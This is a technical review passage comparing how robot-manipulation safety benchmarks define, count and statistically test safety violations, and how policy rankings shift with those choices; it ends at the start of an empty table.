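There are at least three possible explanations. The task may be impossible without a violation, in which case the limit is wrong for that task. The policies may have learned the same bad habit, perhaps from similar demonstrations. Or a safe solution may exist but be too difficult for current policies. The researchers acknowledge that the results don't distinguish between these explanations. SafeStage avoids the problem by keeping only tasks that its designers had confirmed could be solved safely, but a benchmark that reuses existing tasks doesn't have this guarantee.

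### Moving the limits

Since the limits are partly a matter of judgement, Fan and colleagues rescored the same rollouts with different limits. The table gives averages over all the policies on each benchmark.

| Limits | Safe rollouts, LIBERO | Safe rollouts, RoboCasa365 | Unsafe share of successes, RoboCasa365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.1% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| Force limit of 100 N | 60.9% | 26.3% | 71.1% |
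| Force limit of 500 N | 87.0% | 76.8% | 25.5% |
| Movement limit of 50 mm | 84.5% | 49.3% | 45.7% |
| Tilt limit of 30° | 79.1% | 53.0% | 41.2% |
| All limits relaxed | 94.9% | 81.8% | 19.0% |

The force limit affects the measured safety rate most. Raising it from 100 N to 500 N increases the average safety rate on RoboCasa365 from about a quarter to more than three quarters, for exactly the same robot behavior. A statement such as "half of the rollouts were unsafe" therefore means little without the limits. But even with every limit relaxed, about a fifth of the successes on RoboCasa365 were unsafe, so strict limits alone don't explain the gap between success and safety.

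Many of the force violations were also very short, typically lasting a single control step (a twentieth of a second) on LIBERO. When the researchers counted only forces that stayed above 200 N for at least two steps, 10 to 22 per cent of rollouts from the fifteen most successful policies on LIBERO were still unsafe, as were 26 to 46 per cent of successful rollouts on RoboCasa365.

Fan and colleagues say that the ranking of policies holds under moderate changes to the limits. The overall order is fairly stable, but which policy comes first depends on the limit. The same policy stayed first in 72 of 90 comparisons, but in 33 of the 90 the first place couldn't have changed, because the new limit didn't affect any policy's score. In the other 57, the same policy stayed first 39 times. With a force limit of 500 N, the safest policy changed in all five groups of tasks.

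### Training a policy to prefer safe successes

If unsafe successes are common because training never discourages them, adding information about which successes are unsafe should make them less common. Fan and colleagues tested this with π0.5 on one group of LIBERO tasks. The policy succeeded in 1,577 of 1,600 runs. In 202 of those successes it broke a safety condition, almost always by pushing another object more than 5 mm. They then formed 607 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe success from the same starting position.

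The training method, direct preference optimisation, makes the policy more likely to act as in the safe run and less likely to act as in the unsafe one. Let L⁺ be the policy's imitation loss on the safe run, and let Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ be how much its losses on the safe and unsafe runs have changed since this training began. The program minimises

log(1 + exp(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻))) + λL⁺.

The first term falls when the policy moves closer to the safe run than to the unsafe one. The second term keeps the policy imitating the safe run. β and λ set the strengths of the two terms.

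The original policy was safe in 85.0 per cent of 200 test rollouts. The policies from three separate training runs were safe in 90.8 per cent on average, while success fell slightly from 99.5 to 98.7 per cent. Their safety rates ranged from 88.5 to 94.5 per cent, and the smallest improvement was seven rollouts, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Ordinary imitation of randomly chosen safe successes produced a safety rate of only 86.0 per cent, which suggests that the unsafe examples are useful too.

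Both runs in every training pair were successes, so a success score couldn't have guided this training. But the same program labelled the training runs and scored the tests, and training and testing used the same ten tasks. The experiment shows that a policy can learn to satisfy these particular conditions, not that it became more careful about anything else.

### From simulation to a real arm

The simulator calculates contact forces only once per step, so it smooths out brief impacts and its peak forces may be wrong. This is a serious weakness because the force limit affects the benchmark's results so much. The limits are also the same for every object, so pushing a full wine glass by 5 mm counts the same as pushing a tin that far. The scenes contain no people, and the simulator doesn't model heat or spilt liquid.

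Fan and colleagues also ran a small test on a real, low-cost robot arm. The policy, SmolVLA, had to pick up one of four packaged items and put it in a box, with ten attempts for each item. The arm had no suitable force sensors, so one of the researchers watched the videos and checked only whether the robot moved another object and whether the item slipped or fell before its intended release.

The robot succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts, and 4 of those successes (15 per cent) were unsafe. With so few successes, the true figure could be anywhere from about 6 to 34 per cent. Still, the test shows that unsafe successes also occur outside simulation.

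In all four, the item slipped or fell too early and still ended up in the box. In the simulated LIBERO tests, the slip condition was never violated in 14,400 rollouts. The video check was stricter in one respect, because it counted any visible sliding, whereas the simulated condition required a 2 cm drop. Even so, the simulation may miss a kind of accident that is common on real arms.

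## Do different safety measures rank the same policies alike?

Suppose three policies each make 100 attempts to carry a cup of water to a table. Policy A is capable but careless, policy B is clumsy, and policy C never moves.

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 65 | 5 | 9 | 21 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

These numbers give three different orders, depending on the measure.

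| Measure | A | B | C | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 70% | 0% | A, B, C |
| Safe-success rate | 75% | 65% | 0% | A, B, C |
| Violation rate | 23% | 26% | 0% | C, A, B |
| Unsafe-success rate | 20% | 5% | 0% | C, B, A |

C ranks first on the last two measures because it never moves and so can't spill anything. A and B change places because most of B's accidents happen in rollouts that fail the task. B breaks the safety condition in 26 rollouts, but the unsafe-success rate leaves out 21 of them, so B looks four times as safe as A. If B dropped the cup in the other five, which it now completes, its unsafe-success rate would fall to zero.

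The unsafe-success rate is useful for showing how much harm a success score hides, but it is a poor way to choose the safer of two policies. The violation rate is better for that, as long as the tester also checks that the robot does something. (In a real test, the gap between 23 and 26 violations in 100 rollouts could easily be due to chance.)

### Reversals among real policies

The rankings of real policies also change with the safety measure. The table below ranks five of the policies that Fan and colleagues tested on RoboCasa365, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Every column uses the same recorded rollouts, so any differences in rank between columns come from the measure.

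| Policy | Success | Safe success | Violation rate | Unsafe success | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLDX-1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| π0.5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| π0 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

π0 comes first on unsafe success partly because it succeeded in only 32 per cent of its rollouts and so had few successes that could be unsafe. Some of the other ranks are close. The violation rates of π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, for example, differ by only 0.2 percentage points.

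### Counting violations per event

All these measures count rollouts. *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) instead counts violations relative to the number of times a safety rule applied. It tested seven policies on LIBERO and five of them on RoboCasa365, with 50 rollouts per task.

The 20 rules fall into eight categories and are all written in temporal logic. Most concern the order of events. Once the robot grasps an object, it must hold it stably until it lets go. A released object must come to rest within five seconds. The robot must not reach into a drawer that is only half open, and after touching raw food it must not touch anything clean.

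The exact wording of such a rule affects the number of violations counted. "Hold the object stably until release" literally requires a release, so a robot that was still holding the cup correctly when the recording ended would break the rule. The program that Huang and colleagues use does not count this as a violation. Each rule also has a recovery condition, such as the robot regaining a stable grip. Once this condition is met after a violation, the program starts checking again and can count another.

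An occasion on which a rule applies is a triggered event. The main measure is

violations per triggered event = V / N,

where V is the number of violations and N the number of triggered events over all rollouts. If a robot grasps cups ten times and loses its grip once, its rate for the grasp rule is 0.1. This is meant to separate a reliable robot from one that looks safe because it attempts little. For policy C, which triggers no events, the rate would be 0/0. Huang and colleagues therefore also report coverage, the share of the rules triggered in human demonstrations of a task that the policy triggers too.

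### Success and safety on two benchmarks

On LIBERO, the correlation between success and violations per event was −0.99, so the more successful policies were safer by this measure. On RoboCasa365 it was +0.66, which would mean that the more successful policies were less safe, but this figure comes from five policies and is not statistically significant.

OpenVLA probably accounts for much of the LIBERO result. In SafeVLA-Bench it succeeded in 69 per cent of LIBERO rollouts, while the other four policies that appear in both studies each succeeded in more than 93 per cent. One outlier can produce a strong correlation by itself. For example, six hypothetical policies might succeed in 94 to 99 per cent of rollouts and break rules in 3 to 8 per cent, with the violation rate rising as the success rate rises. Adding a seventh with 70 per cent success and 27 per cent violations would give a correlation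 of −0.93 between the two rates, even though the correlation among the first six is positive.

Huang and colleagues argue that their RoboCasa365 result can't be explained by capable policies doing more and so having more chances to break a rule, because their measure divides violations by the number of chances. But in their data, capable policies triggered fewer of the events that count as chances. Across both benchmarks, the correlation between success and events per rollout was −0.97, because failing robots try again, regrasp objects and bump into things. Dividing by events therefore favors less capable policies.

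For example, suppose every unsafe rollout of policies A and B contains one violation, and that A triggers four events per rollout while B triggers eight because it keeps losing the cup and picking it up again. A then has 23 violations in 400 events, or 0.058 per event, and B has 26 in 800, or 0.033. B looks much safer than A per event, although it caused more violations.

The problem may be worst for collisions. The program counts an unwanted contact as a violation only if it lasts more than 20 time steps (one second), but brief contacts appear to count as triggered events. If so, a brief contact, such as a knock against a cupboard, lowers the robot's collision rate.

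Huang and colleagues found the same ranking of policies on both benchmarks whether they used violations per event or a per-rollout measure. The graph showing this labels the per-rollout measure as the share of rule checks that failed, which is not quite the same as the share of unsafe rollouts. When they used the share of rollouts with at least one violation, the RoboCasa365 correlation fell from +0.66 to +0.40, and the LIBERO correlation stayed at −0.99.

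The denominator did affect whether better training seemed to make a policy safer. Huang and colleagues compared three versions of GR00T N1.5 that differed only in their training, and success rose from 17.8 per cent for the weakest to 54.7 per cent for the strongest. Violations fell by 26 per cent, but so did triggered events, so the rate per event stayed at about 0.05. Someone living with the robot would have noticed fewer accidents, even though the robot was no safer by the per-event measure.

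The flat average also combined changes in opposite directions. As training improved, violations of the grasp rule fell from 0.044 to 0.025 per event, while violations of the rule about getting contents into the right container rose from 0.038 to 0.082. The two types of rule on collisions and on starting an action under safe conditions accounted for 88 per cent of all events, so they largely determined the average. A tester who gave every rule equal weight could have reached a different conclusion.

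### How reliable are the event counts?

Huang and colleagues tested the program for false alarms by running it on recordings of people operating the robots. On RoboCasa365, 0.73 per cent of rule checks on the human recordings found a violation, compared with 6.6 per cent for the policies. On LIBERO, the figures were 0.10 and 0.8 per cent. The policies' rates were eight or nine times as high, slightly less than the "one-to-two order-of-magnitude gap" they claim. The human recordings contain only successful runs, so some of the gap comes from the policies' failures.

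A human reviewer examined all 81 violations that the program found in these recordings and agreed with every one, which is good evidence against false alarms. The evidence about missed violations is weaker, because the reviewer examined only 19 of the checks that the program had passed. All 19 were correct, but the error rate among passed checks could still be as high as about 15 per cent.

Huang and colleagues also varied seven numerical thresholds one at a time. Changing six of them altered none of the 6,680 verdicts. Doubling the seventh, the time limit for unwanted contact, from 20 steps to 40 reduced agreement with the reviewer from 100 to 75 per cent.

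That test used human demonstrations, which contained few violations, so it doesn't show that the policies' ranking would stay the same if the thresholds changed. When Fan and colleagues halved the force limit and compared safety rates on the policies' own rollouts, only about three quarters of the pairs of policies kept their order.

The two groups also chose their contact limits differently. Fan and colleagues took their 200 N limit from a standard, but Huang and colleagues set their one-second limit at the 90th percentile of measured contact times, so it identifies unusually long contacts, whether or not they last long enough to cause damage.

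### The same five policies in two studies

Huang et al. and Fan et al. each tested π0, π0.5, GR00T N1.5, GR00T N1.6 and RLDX-1 on RoboCasa365. The table gives the SafeVLA-Bench figures.

| Policy | Success | Unsafe rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 32.4% | 55.9% |
| π0.5 | 42.3% | 48.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 47.2% | 59.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 53.6% | 49.0% |
| RLDX-1 | 58.4% | 46.9% |

The correlation between these two columns is about −0.55, so the more successful policies tended to be safer. The closest equivalent in SafeManip, which also uses the share of rollouts with a violation, is +0.40, so the relationship is reversed for the same five models.

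With only five policies, this could be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation is about −0.96 to +0.65 in SafeVLA-Bench and about −0.75 to +0.95 in SafeManip. The intervals overlap widely and both include zero, so neither study shows whether more successful policies tend to be safer on RoboCasa365.

The tasks also differed. SafeManip used 50, many of which require several skills in sequence, whereas SafeVLA-Bench used 18 single-skill tasks. In SafeVLA-Bench, GR00T N1.6 ran with different random seeds from the other four policies, although leaving it out changes the correlation only slightly, to −0.49. Both papers list the same trained version of RLDX-1, but the versions of the other models may not match. Huang and colleagues took GR00T N1.6 from a leaderboard submission with unpublished training data, so it is hard to check their statement that all five policies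 learned from the same demonstrations.

The rules differ even more. In SafeVLA-Bench, a single time step with force above 200 N is a violation, and on RoboCasa365 the force typically stayed above the limit for no more than about a fifth of a second. SafeManip's collision rule applies at any force, but only if contact lasts more than a second. An arm that hits a cupboard with 300 N and bounces off therefore breaks only the SafeVLA-Bench rule, while one that rests lightly against the cupboard for two seconds breaks only the SafeManip rule.

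The two benchmarks also treat a tilted cup differently. SafeVLA-Bench measures how far a held object has turned from its original orientation. On RoboCasa365, 47 per cent of the rollouts where its tilt limit applied exceeded that limit. SafeManip's grasp rule checks whether the object moves relative to the gripper, so a robot that grips a cup of water firmly and turns its wrist by 40 degrees satisfies the rule, even though the water may spill.

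SafeManip's rule on raw food could make capable policies look worse. RoboCasa has no way to clean the gripper, so a robot that has touched raw meat breaks the rule if it then touches something clean for more than a second. A policy that never picks up the meat avoids this violation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can break the rule by doing the task exactly as demonstrated, and they treat this as a property of the benchmark, but their overall rate appears to include these violations. Including them might explain part of the positive correlation on RoboCasa365, particularly since the rule never applies on LIBERO.

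These differences affect the measured level of safety as well as the ranking. On single-skill RoboCasa365 tasks, SafeManip found a violation in about 12 per cent of rollouts, averaged over its policies. The five policies in the table averaged 52 per cent in SafeVLA-Bench. Random seeds are very unlikely to explain a gap that large. The main reason is probably the difference in rules, though different scenes and trained versions of the policies may contribute.

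RLDX-1 did have the highest safe-success rate of the five policies in both studies. It also had the highest success rate in SafeVLA-Bench, so its safe-success rate may reflect its ability more than its caution.

### OpenVLA comes last and first

The LIBERO results are easier to compare because both studies used the same four groups of ten tasks. In SafeManip, OpenVLA had the highest rate of collision violations among seven policies, at 0.128 per event, and its unwanted contacts lasted longest.

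In SafeVLA-Bench, OpenVLA exceeded the 200 N force limit in 8.9 per cent of rollouts, averaged over the four groups, which was the lowest rate of the eighteen policies. OpenVLA therefore ranked best by this definition of dangerous contact, although it ranked worst by another.

Both results could be correct, because a weak policy may often get stuck against an object without hitting anything hard, which would produce long contacts but few high forces. The published figures fit this explanation but don't prove it, since neither study scored OpenVLA's contacts for both force and duration.

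Other measures rank OpenVLA in between. It came thirteenth of eighteen by violation rate and third from last by severity. Its severity result is poor partly because parts of the arm touched each other in about 7 per cent of its rollouts, and SafeVLA-Bench gives any such contact the maximum severity score. SafeManip's collision rule doesn't cover contact between parts of the robot.

On the LIBERO tasks, success is also much more closely linked to safety under SafeManip's rules than under SafeVLA-Bench's. Five of the policies appear in both tests (OpenVLA, π0, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and Cosmos Policy). In SafeVLA-Bench, their success rates range from 69.4 to 97.1 per cent, but their violation rates are all between 21.6 and 22.9 per cent. The correlation between success and violation rates is about −0.30, compared with −0.99 in SafeManip.

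### Robots that do nothing, and robots that do more

Policy C has real counterparts. Huang and colleagues added a long prompt to one version of GR00T N1.5, telling it to put safety before success and listing hazards to avoid. Judged by violation rate alone, the prompt made the robot safer, because the rate fell from 71.8 to 65.1 per cent, but the success rate also fell, from 43.9 to 6.9 per cent.

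*MANIGUARD* shows how much apparent safety can come from inaction. Three models that had not been trained on the benchmark's tasks were safe in 78 to 83 per cent of all rollouts but almost never succeeded. In between half and four fifths of their safe rollouts, they touched nothing relevant to the task. When those inactive rollouts are excluded, the models broke a safety rule in 30 to 54 per cent of the rest, which the benchmark calls engaged rollouts.

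Training on safe demonstrations then had opposite effects on the two measures. For π0, the violation rate over all rollouts rose from 16.7 to 23.8 per cent, and for SmolVLA, a smaller vision-language-action model, it rose from 16.8 to 37.3 per cent. Yet both models broke rules less often when they engaged. Their overall rates rose because

violation rate = engagement rate × violation rate when engaged,

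and engagement increased by more than the risk fell. A household would see more accidents after the training, but also a robot that did much more and was more careful when it did.

Even among trained policies, the best one depends on how a tester counts inaction. The table compares π0 and π0.5 after training.

| Share of rollouts | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 32.0% | 31.8% |
| Engaged | 95.8% | 84% |
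| Any violation | 23.8% | 17.5% |
| Engaged and safe, out of all rollouts | 72.0% | 66% |
| Safe, out of engaged rollouts | 75% | 79% |

π0 leads on the fourth measure because it engages more often, and π0.5 leads on the fifth because it is safer when it engages. The last measure is probably the better guide to how carefully a policy handles objects. But it also has a weakness, since a policy could improve its score by engaging only with easy tasks.

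*MANIGUARD* ignores anything that happens before the robot first touches a relevant object. This did not affect the published results, because the first violation always came after that contact.

According to Fan and colleagues, Cui and colleagues' LIBERO-Safety benchmark instead includes safety in its success condition, so its "success rate" is close to what other researchers call the safe-success rate. Policy A would score 75 per cent on it, not 95. A reader who compared that with a success rate from the original LIBERO might wrongly conclude that A had become less capable. The score also doesn't show whether the other 25 rollouts were harmless failures or spills.

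The benchmarks also differ in how the policies they test were trained. SafeManip and SafeVLA-Bench score existing policies on existing tasks. Cui and colleagues first trained the models used in their physical tests on demonstrations from a set of 19,664 collision-free examples, which a motion planner generated and people screened. They excluded the hardest level of each group of tasks from that training.

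The accompanying table sets out the main choices.

| Benchmark | Example of a violation | How it treats success and inaction | Preparation of the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeManip | Unwanted contact for over a second | Divides violations by events; reports success separately | None |
| SafeVLA-Bench | Any contact above 200 N | Counts all rollouts; reports success separately | None |
| *MANIGUARD* | Dropping or toppling an object | Reports all rollouts and engaged rollouts | Untrained models, and models trained on safe demonstrations |
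| LIBERO-Safety | Coming too close to an obstacle | Includes safety in success | Training on collision-free demonstrations for the physical tests |

### Definition or protocol?

Some of these disagreements come only from how safety is defined. The SafeVLA-Bench rankings, and the order of π0 and π0.5 in *MANIGUARD*, reverse within a single set of rollouts, so seeds, tasks and training can't explain the reversals. They result from whether the measure includes failures, severity or inaction.

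Different definitions of safety are the most likely reason OpenVLA ranked last on LIBERO in one study and first in the other. Both studies used the same tasks, but one set a limit on duration and the other set a limit on force. The studies may also have used different trained versions of OpenVLA, but those versions would have to behave very differently to explain the change in rank.

The choice of tasks can affect a policy's measured safety as much as the definition of safety does. Under the same SafeManip rules, the share of unsafe rollouts on RoboCasa365 rose from 12 per cent on single-skill tasks to 60 per cent on the longest ones, so two laboratories using identical rules could report violation rates that differ fivefold. For their results to be comparable, they would need to use the same tasks, kitchens and objects, because RoboCasa365 has one set of test scenes that resembles the training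 data and another that doesn't.

Results can be hard to reconcile even within a single paper. Huang and colleagues report a violation rate of 71.8 per cent for one version of GR00T N1.5 in their test of safety prompts. In their comparison of training methods, what appears to be the same version broke a rule in 35.5 per cent of rollouts and succeeded more often. The paper gives no obvious reason for the difference.

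The opposite correlations on RoboCasa365 can't be attributed to either cause, because the rules, the tasks and possibly the trained versions of the policies all changed at once, and five policies are too few to rule out chance. Scoring one set of recorded rollouts with both sets of rules would directly test whether the rules cause the difference. This looks feasible, since both programs score recorded simulator data after the robot has finished, but neither group reports having done it.

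## Would one definition make results comparable?

SafeManip and SafeVLA-Bench used different contact rules, and OpenVLA came last under one and first under the other. A shared definition would remove that kind of disagreement, but it is less clear what researchers should share. They could adopt one definition for every task, or a library of conditions from which each task takes the ones it needs. They could also give up on a general definition and write a safety case for each use, which is a structured argument that covers the hazards, the operating conditions and the evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

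Two household tasks help compare these positions. In one, a robot arm wipes a kitchen counter, so it has to press on the surface. In the other, it must carry a cup past a vase without touching the vase.

### One definition for every task

With a single definition of safety, researchers could compare any two policies, and nobody could choose the measure that makes their own policy look safest. The definition would also apply to tasks that nobody had foreseen.

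A definition that suits both the counter and the vase is hard to find. A 1 kg vase that is 30 cm tall and 10 cm wide at the base tips over when pushed at the rim with about 1.6 N. (Its weight of 9.8 N acts 5 cm from the edge of the base and the push acts 30 cm up, so it tips at 9.8 × 5/30 N.) If wiping the counter takes 10 N, a universal force limit would have to be above 10 N to allow the wiping and below 1.6 N to protect the vase.

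A more abstract definition avoids this conflict. *Physical AI*, for example, describes safety as keeping risks within stated limits during learning and operation. This covers both tasks, but two laboratories could still set different limits. The execution guarantee needs no such limits, but a robot that topples the vase and still delivers the cup would satisfy it.

*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* argues against a single definition and describes safety along several axes, including contact force, stability, statistical risk and human comfort.

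### A shared library of conditions

A library could supply a force limit for the counter and a ban on touching the vase. The wiping task would use both, and the cup task only the ban. SafeVLA-Bench and SafeManip already work roughly this way. The contact-rich survey describes force limits that could go into such a library. They can limit the size of a force, how fast it rises and its total effect over time, and can differ between surfaces and phases of a task.

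This works for both tasks and lets testers compare policies one condition at a time. For example, a tester can compare how often a wiping policy and a cup-carrying policy touch a vase, even though their tasks differ.

However, a library will have gaps because, as Luo and colleagues point out, many hazards come from physical relations specific to a task, not from direct collisions. The numerical limits also need careful interpretation, since Fan and colleagues describe theirs as simulator proxies, not certification limits for the real world.

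Even a sensible safety condition can give misleading scores when a task requires contact. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) scored robots that had to push a bowl without touching the table. Their rule was that whenever the contact sensor read above 100, the gripper's height had to be above 0.25. Each rollout's score measured how far it was from breaking the rule. Rollouts in which the robot never touched the bowl scored about 80, because the sensor read about 20, which is 80 below the threshold. Rollouts with contact scored around zero. Kress-Gazit and colleagues explain that the sensor and height signals have different ranges. A tester who averaged these scores would rank a robot that never touched the bowl as the safest, even though it had not done the task.

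### A safety case for each use

A safety case for the cup would cover the actual vase, the people in the room and the cup's contents. One for the counter might include the risks of scratching the surface by pressing too hard and of dragging the vase along with a loose cloth. A safety case can also account for differences in severity that don't show up in a violation rate, since an owner may accept ten scratches but not one broken heirloom.

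*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for automated laboratories, lists measures that could serve as evidence, including incidents per operating hour (sorted by severity), the delay between detecting a hazard and starting to respond, and the share of intended operating conditions in which the system can work safely. It also recommends studying near misses.

Requiring a separate safety case for each task can be too expensive, and the results may not be comparable. An owner who teaches a robot arm a new task every week can't commission a new safety case each time. Two developers may list different hazards for the same task, and a developer who wants to sell a robot has a reason to leave out inconvenient ones.

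The library looks like the best of the three for comparing policies across papers, provided that researchers fix the limits of the conditions as well as their names. The safety case is better for deciding whether a particular robot should work in a particular kitchen, and results from the library can be part of its evidence. A single definition is most useful as a reminder of what both should cover, but it can't replace either because it leaves out the numbers that a comparison needs.

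### Counting the same events

Two laboratories with identical conditions can still report different totals if they count violations differently. *Alpha* (2026) introduces faults on purpose to test robot arms directed by language models. In its most severe setting, the safety monitor recorded 124 violations when it counted every scan, but only 2 when it counted separate incidents, which lasted 602 simulation steps in total. The number of incidents stayed the same when the researchers varied the time window for merging violations from 1 to 60 steps. Either count is reasonable, but readers need to know which one a paper uses.

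*Alpha*'s monitor counted the same long contact many times. *RT-Safe* (2026), which tests simulated agents on street routes with traffic, records a violation and the collision that results from it as two events. It also separates active from passive contact, and the agent loses time only for active contact. A laboratory that merged these categories would get a different number from the same run.

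### How much evidence is enough?

Agreement on definitions and counting would still leave the amount of evidence open. Suppose a robot breaks a condition with probability p in each rollout, and the rollouts are independent. The chance of n rollouts without a violation is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If this chance is below 5 per cent, a clean record would be surprising, so the tester can reject that value of p. The largest value that survives is the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound:

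p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 50, the bound is 1 − 0.05^0.02, or about 5.8 per cent. A robot that completes 50 rollouts without an accident could still have one in about every 17 rollouts.

The figure of about 3,000 clean rollouts for a rate below one in a thousand comes from setting p to 0.001 and solving for n:

n = log 0.05 / log 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

Running 2,995 rollouts takes about 100 hours at two minutes each, including the time to reset the scene. If one violation occurs, the number of rollouts required rises to about 4,740.

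The test is also hard to pass unless a policy's true violation rate is far below the limit. A policy with a true rate of 0.05 per cent, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 rollouts without a violation. At 0.01 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent.

These calculations assume that the tester drew the starting conditions independently of one another from the conditions in which the robot will work. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) recommend writing down before the test how many rollouts to run and how to choose the starting conditions. The assumption fails if the tester keeps running rollouts until the results look good, or if the light changes during the test as the sun sets.

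Vincent and colleagues tested a policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. It succeeded in 4 of 50 rollouts when they put another red object in view, and in 38 of 50 (76 per cent) when they used objects of other colours. The lower bounds on its success rate were 3.5 and 64.1 per cent, so the second result only justifies claiming a success rate of at least about 64 per cent.

Adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes makes the bound as tight as possible, but it also means that two laboratories with identical results can publish different bounds. After 50 rollouts without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 5.8 per cent if the random number were 0, 4.5 per cent if it were 0.5, and zero if it were above 0.95. The method is right 95 per cent of the time over many uses, but the ordinary bound, which always uses 0, seems preferable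 for published safety figures.

### Averages, probabilities and worst cases

The calculation above works for a violation probability because each rollout either breaks the condition or doesn't. A mean cost also depends on how large the costs are. If no cost can exceed B, 50 rollouts with no cost show only that the mean is at most 0.058B, which is 0.058 when B is 1 and 5.8 when B is 100. If there is no maximum, no number of zero-cost rollouts can bound the mean, because a very rare accident could have an arbitrarily high cost.

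Vincent and colleagues also give a bound for continuous measurements that holds for every possible limit at once. If it is applied to peak force, a reader can choose any limit and calculate the largest plausible share of rollouts above it. This helps when laboratories disagree about the limit, but the bound is looser. With 50 rollouts, a standard version adds about 17 percentage points to the observed share, and theirs adds slightly less. A tester using the standard version would need about 15,000 rollouts to add only one point.

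A worst-case claim, like any hard limit, needs a proof. Testing can only disprove it, by finding a starting position or a push that makes the robot fail. Vincent and colleagues note that available proof methods usually strictly limit how complex the policy and the model of its surroundings can be.

### Is one policy safer than another?

Testers comparing two policies have to allow for chance in both sets of results. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recorded collisions as well as success for three policies that flipped and served a pancake.

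| Policy | Successes | Collisions | Upper bound on collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 of 18 | 0 | 15% |
| B | 11 of 17 | 2 | 33% |
| C | 4 of 23 | 0 | 12% |

Only B had any collisions. But if A and B were equally safe and had two collisions between them, both collisions would occur in B's rollouts 23 per cent of the time by chance. C has the lowest bound only because it had the most rollouts.

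Testers who add rollouts until a difference appears will get too many false results from an ordinary test, because each extra look at the data is another chance for one. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) present a test called STEP that permits repeated looks. The tester sets the maximum number of rollouts and the acceptable chance of a false result in advance. STEP divides that chance evenly among the possible stopping points and calculates which combinations of successes justify stopping at each one.

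In a towel-folding task, one policy succeeded in 56 per cent of 50 rollouts and another in 92 per cent. STEP would have needed only 19 rollouts of each policy to detect the difference. Two comparisons with smaller differences, 59 against 68 per cent and 68 against 76 per cent, were still undecided after 100 rollouts per policy. Snyder and colleagues estimate that reliable answers would take about 500 rollouts, roughly ten times the usual number.

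STEP works for any yes-or-no outcome, so testers could use it to compare violation rates. In a simulated cube-stacking task, one policy succeeded in none of its 500 rollouts and the other in 3 per cent. STEP needed 225 rollouts of each policy to tell them apart, with a 1 per cent chance of a false result. This suggests that telling apart violation rates of 0 and 3 per cent would take about as many.

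Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended this approach to any score between 0 and 1. Their method, N-SCORE, keeps a running number X that starts at 1. After one rollout of each policy, the program multiplies X by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ is the new policy's score and r₀ the old policy's. The stake ξ lies between 0 and 1, and the program sets it using earlier rollouts only. If the new policy is no better on average, the chance that X ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the tester can stop when it does. For example, with ξ = 0.5 and a difference of 0.4 every time, X grows by a fifth with each pair and passes 20 after 17 pairs.

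On five simulated tasks, N-SCORE used 598 rollouts in total when the score gave partial credit for completed steps. STEP, scoring only success or failure, used 1,280, and a fixed plan would have used 2,000. On five real tasks, N-SCORE used 286 rollouts and STEP used 376, while a fixed plan would have used 500. An older method that also accepts partial credit needed 260 on the real tasks, so most of the reduction there probably came from the more detailed score.

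N-SCORE could compare average severity, which also runs from 0 to 1, but it would still need many rollouts when accidents are rare. If two policies differ only in an occasional violation by the old one, each violation can at most double X, so the old policy must commit at least five before X passes 20. That takes about 170 rollouts of each policy at a violation rate of 3 per cent, and about 5,000 at 0.1 per cent.

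Comparing the average distance from the vase would be faster, because every rollout gives a different value. But a policy that stays farther away on average may still hit the vase more often.

Testing more conditions also raises the chance of finding a false difference. If two equally safe policies are compared on eight independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of showing a false difference, the chance of at least one is 34 per cent. In a comparison over three tasks, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues limited the overall chance to 3 per cent by allowing 1 per cent for each task. Researchers who test eight safety conditions should make a similar correction or choose their main condition beforehand.

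### What guidance asks authors to report

The December 2025 contact-rich survey recommends reporting at least task success, violations, their severity, efficiency, and how much results vary between random seeds or repeated runs. It also recommends reporting physical measurements such as peak force, how researchers tuned the method, and, where possible, results under disturbances.

The survey recommends basing any analysis of trade-offs on the numbers of successful, violating and safe-successful rollouts. Together with the total number of rollouts, these counts show how many fall into each of the four combinations of success and safety. The survey excludes imitation learning without an active safety mechanism, but these recommendations do not depend on how a robot learned.

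Kress-Gazit and colleagues focus on how to run the test. They want success defined precisely beforehand, by someone other than the person who will judge the rollouts. When three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then knock the cup over while putting it down, two called this a failure and one a success. The group also recommends alternating between policies without telling the evaluator which one is running, and describing failures in words.

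They ask authors to report the starting conditions and to match them between policies. One of their shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts from four starting positions. After someone reorganised the laboratory, it failed in all eight rollouts from the same positions. A safety figure could presumably go out of date just as quickly.

This minimum guidance does not require authors to report where a safety limit came from, how often the robot was near the hazard, or how often a person intervened. *Alpha* also accounts for all 169 attempts from its pilot phase, another useful practice because it lets readers see that no unfavorable results were left out.

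Shared testing would also help. RoboArena collects crowd-sourced evaluations of policies on a common type of real robot, and N-SCORE distinguished all four policies it compared there. But those scores measure task progress, and the contact-rich survey found that safety benchmarks are still few and lack a standard way to evaluate contact forces.

### A report for an invented policy

The accompanying table combines this guidance with the missing items, for an invented policy that wipes a counter on which a vase sometimes stands.

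| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
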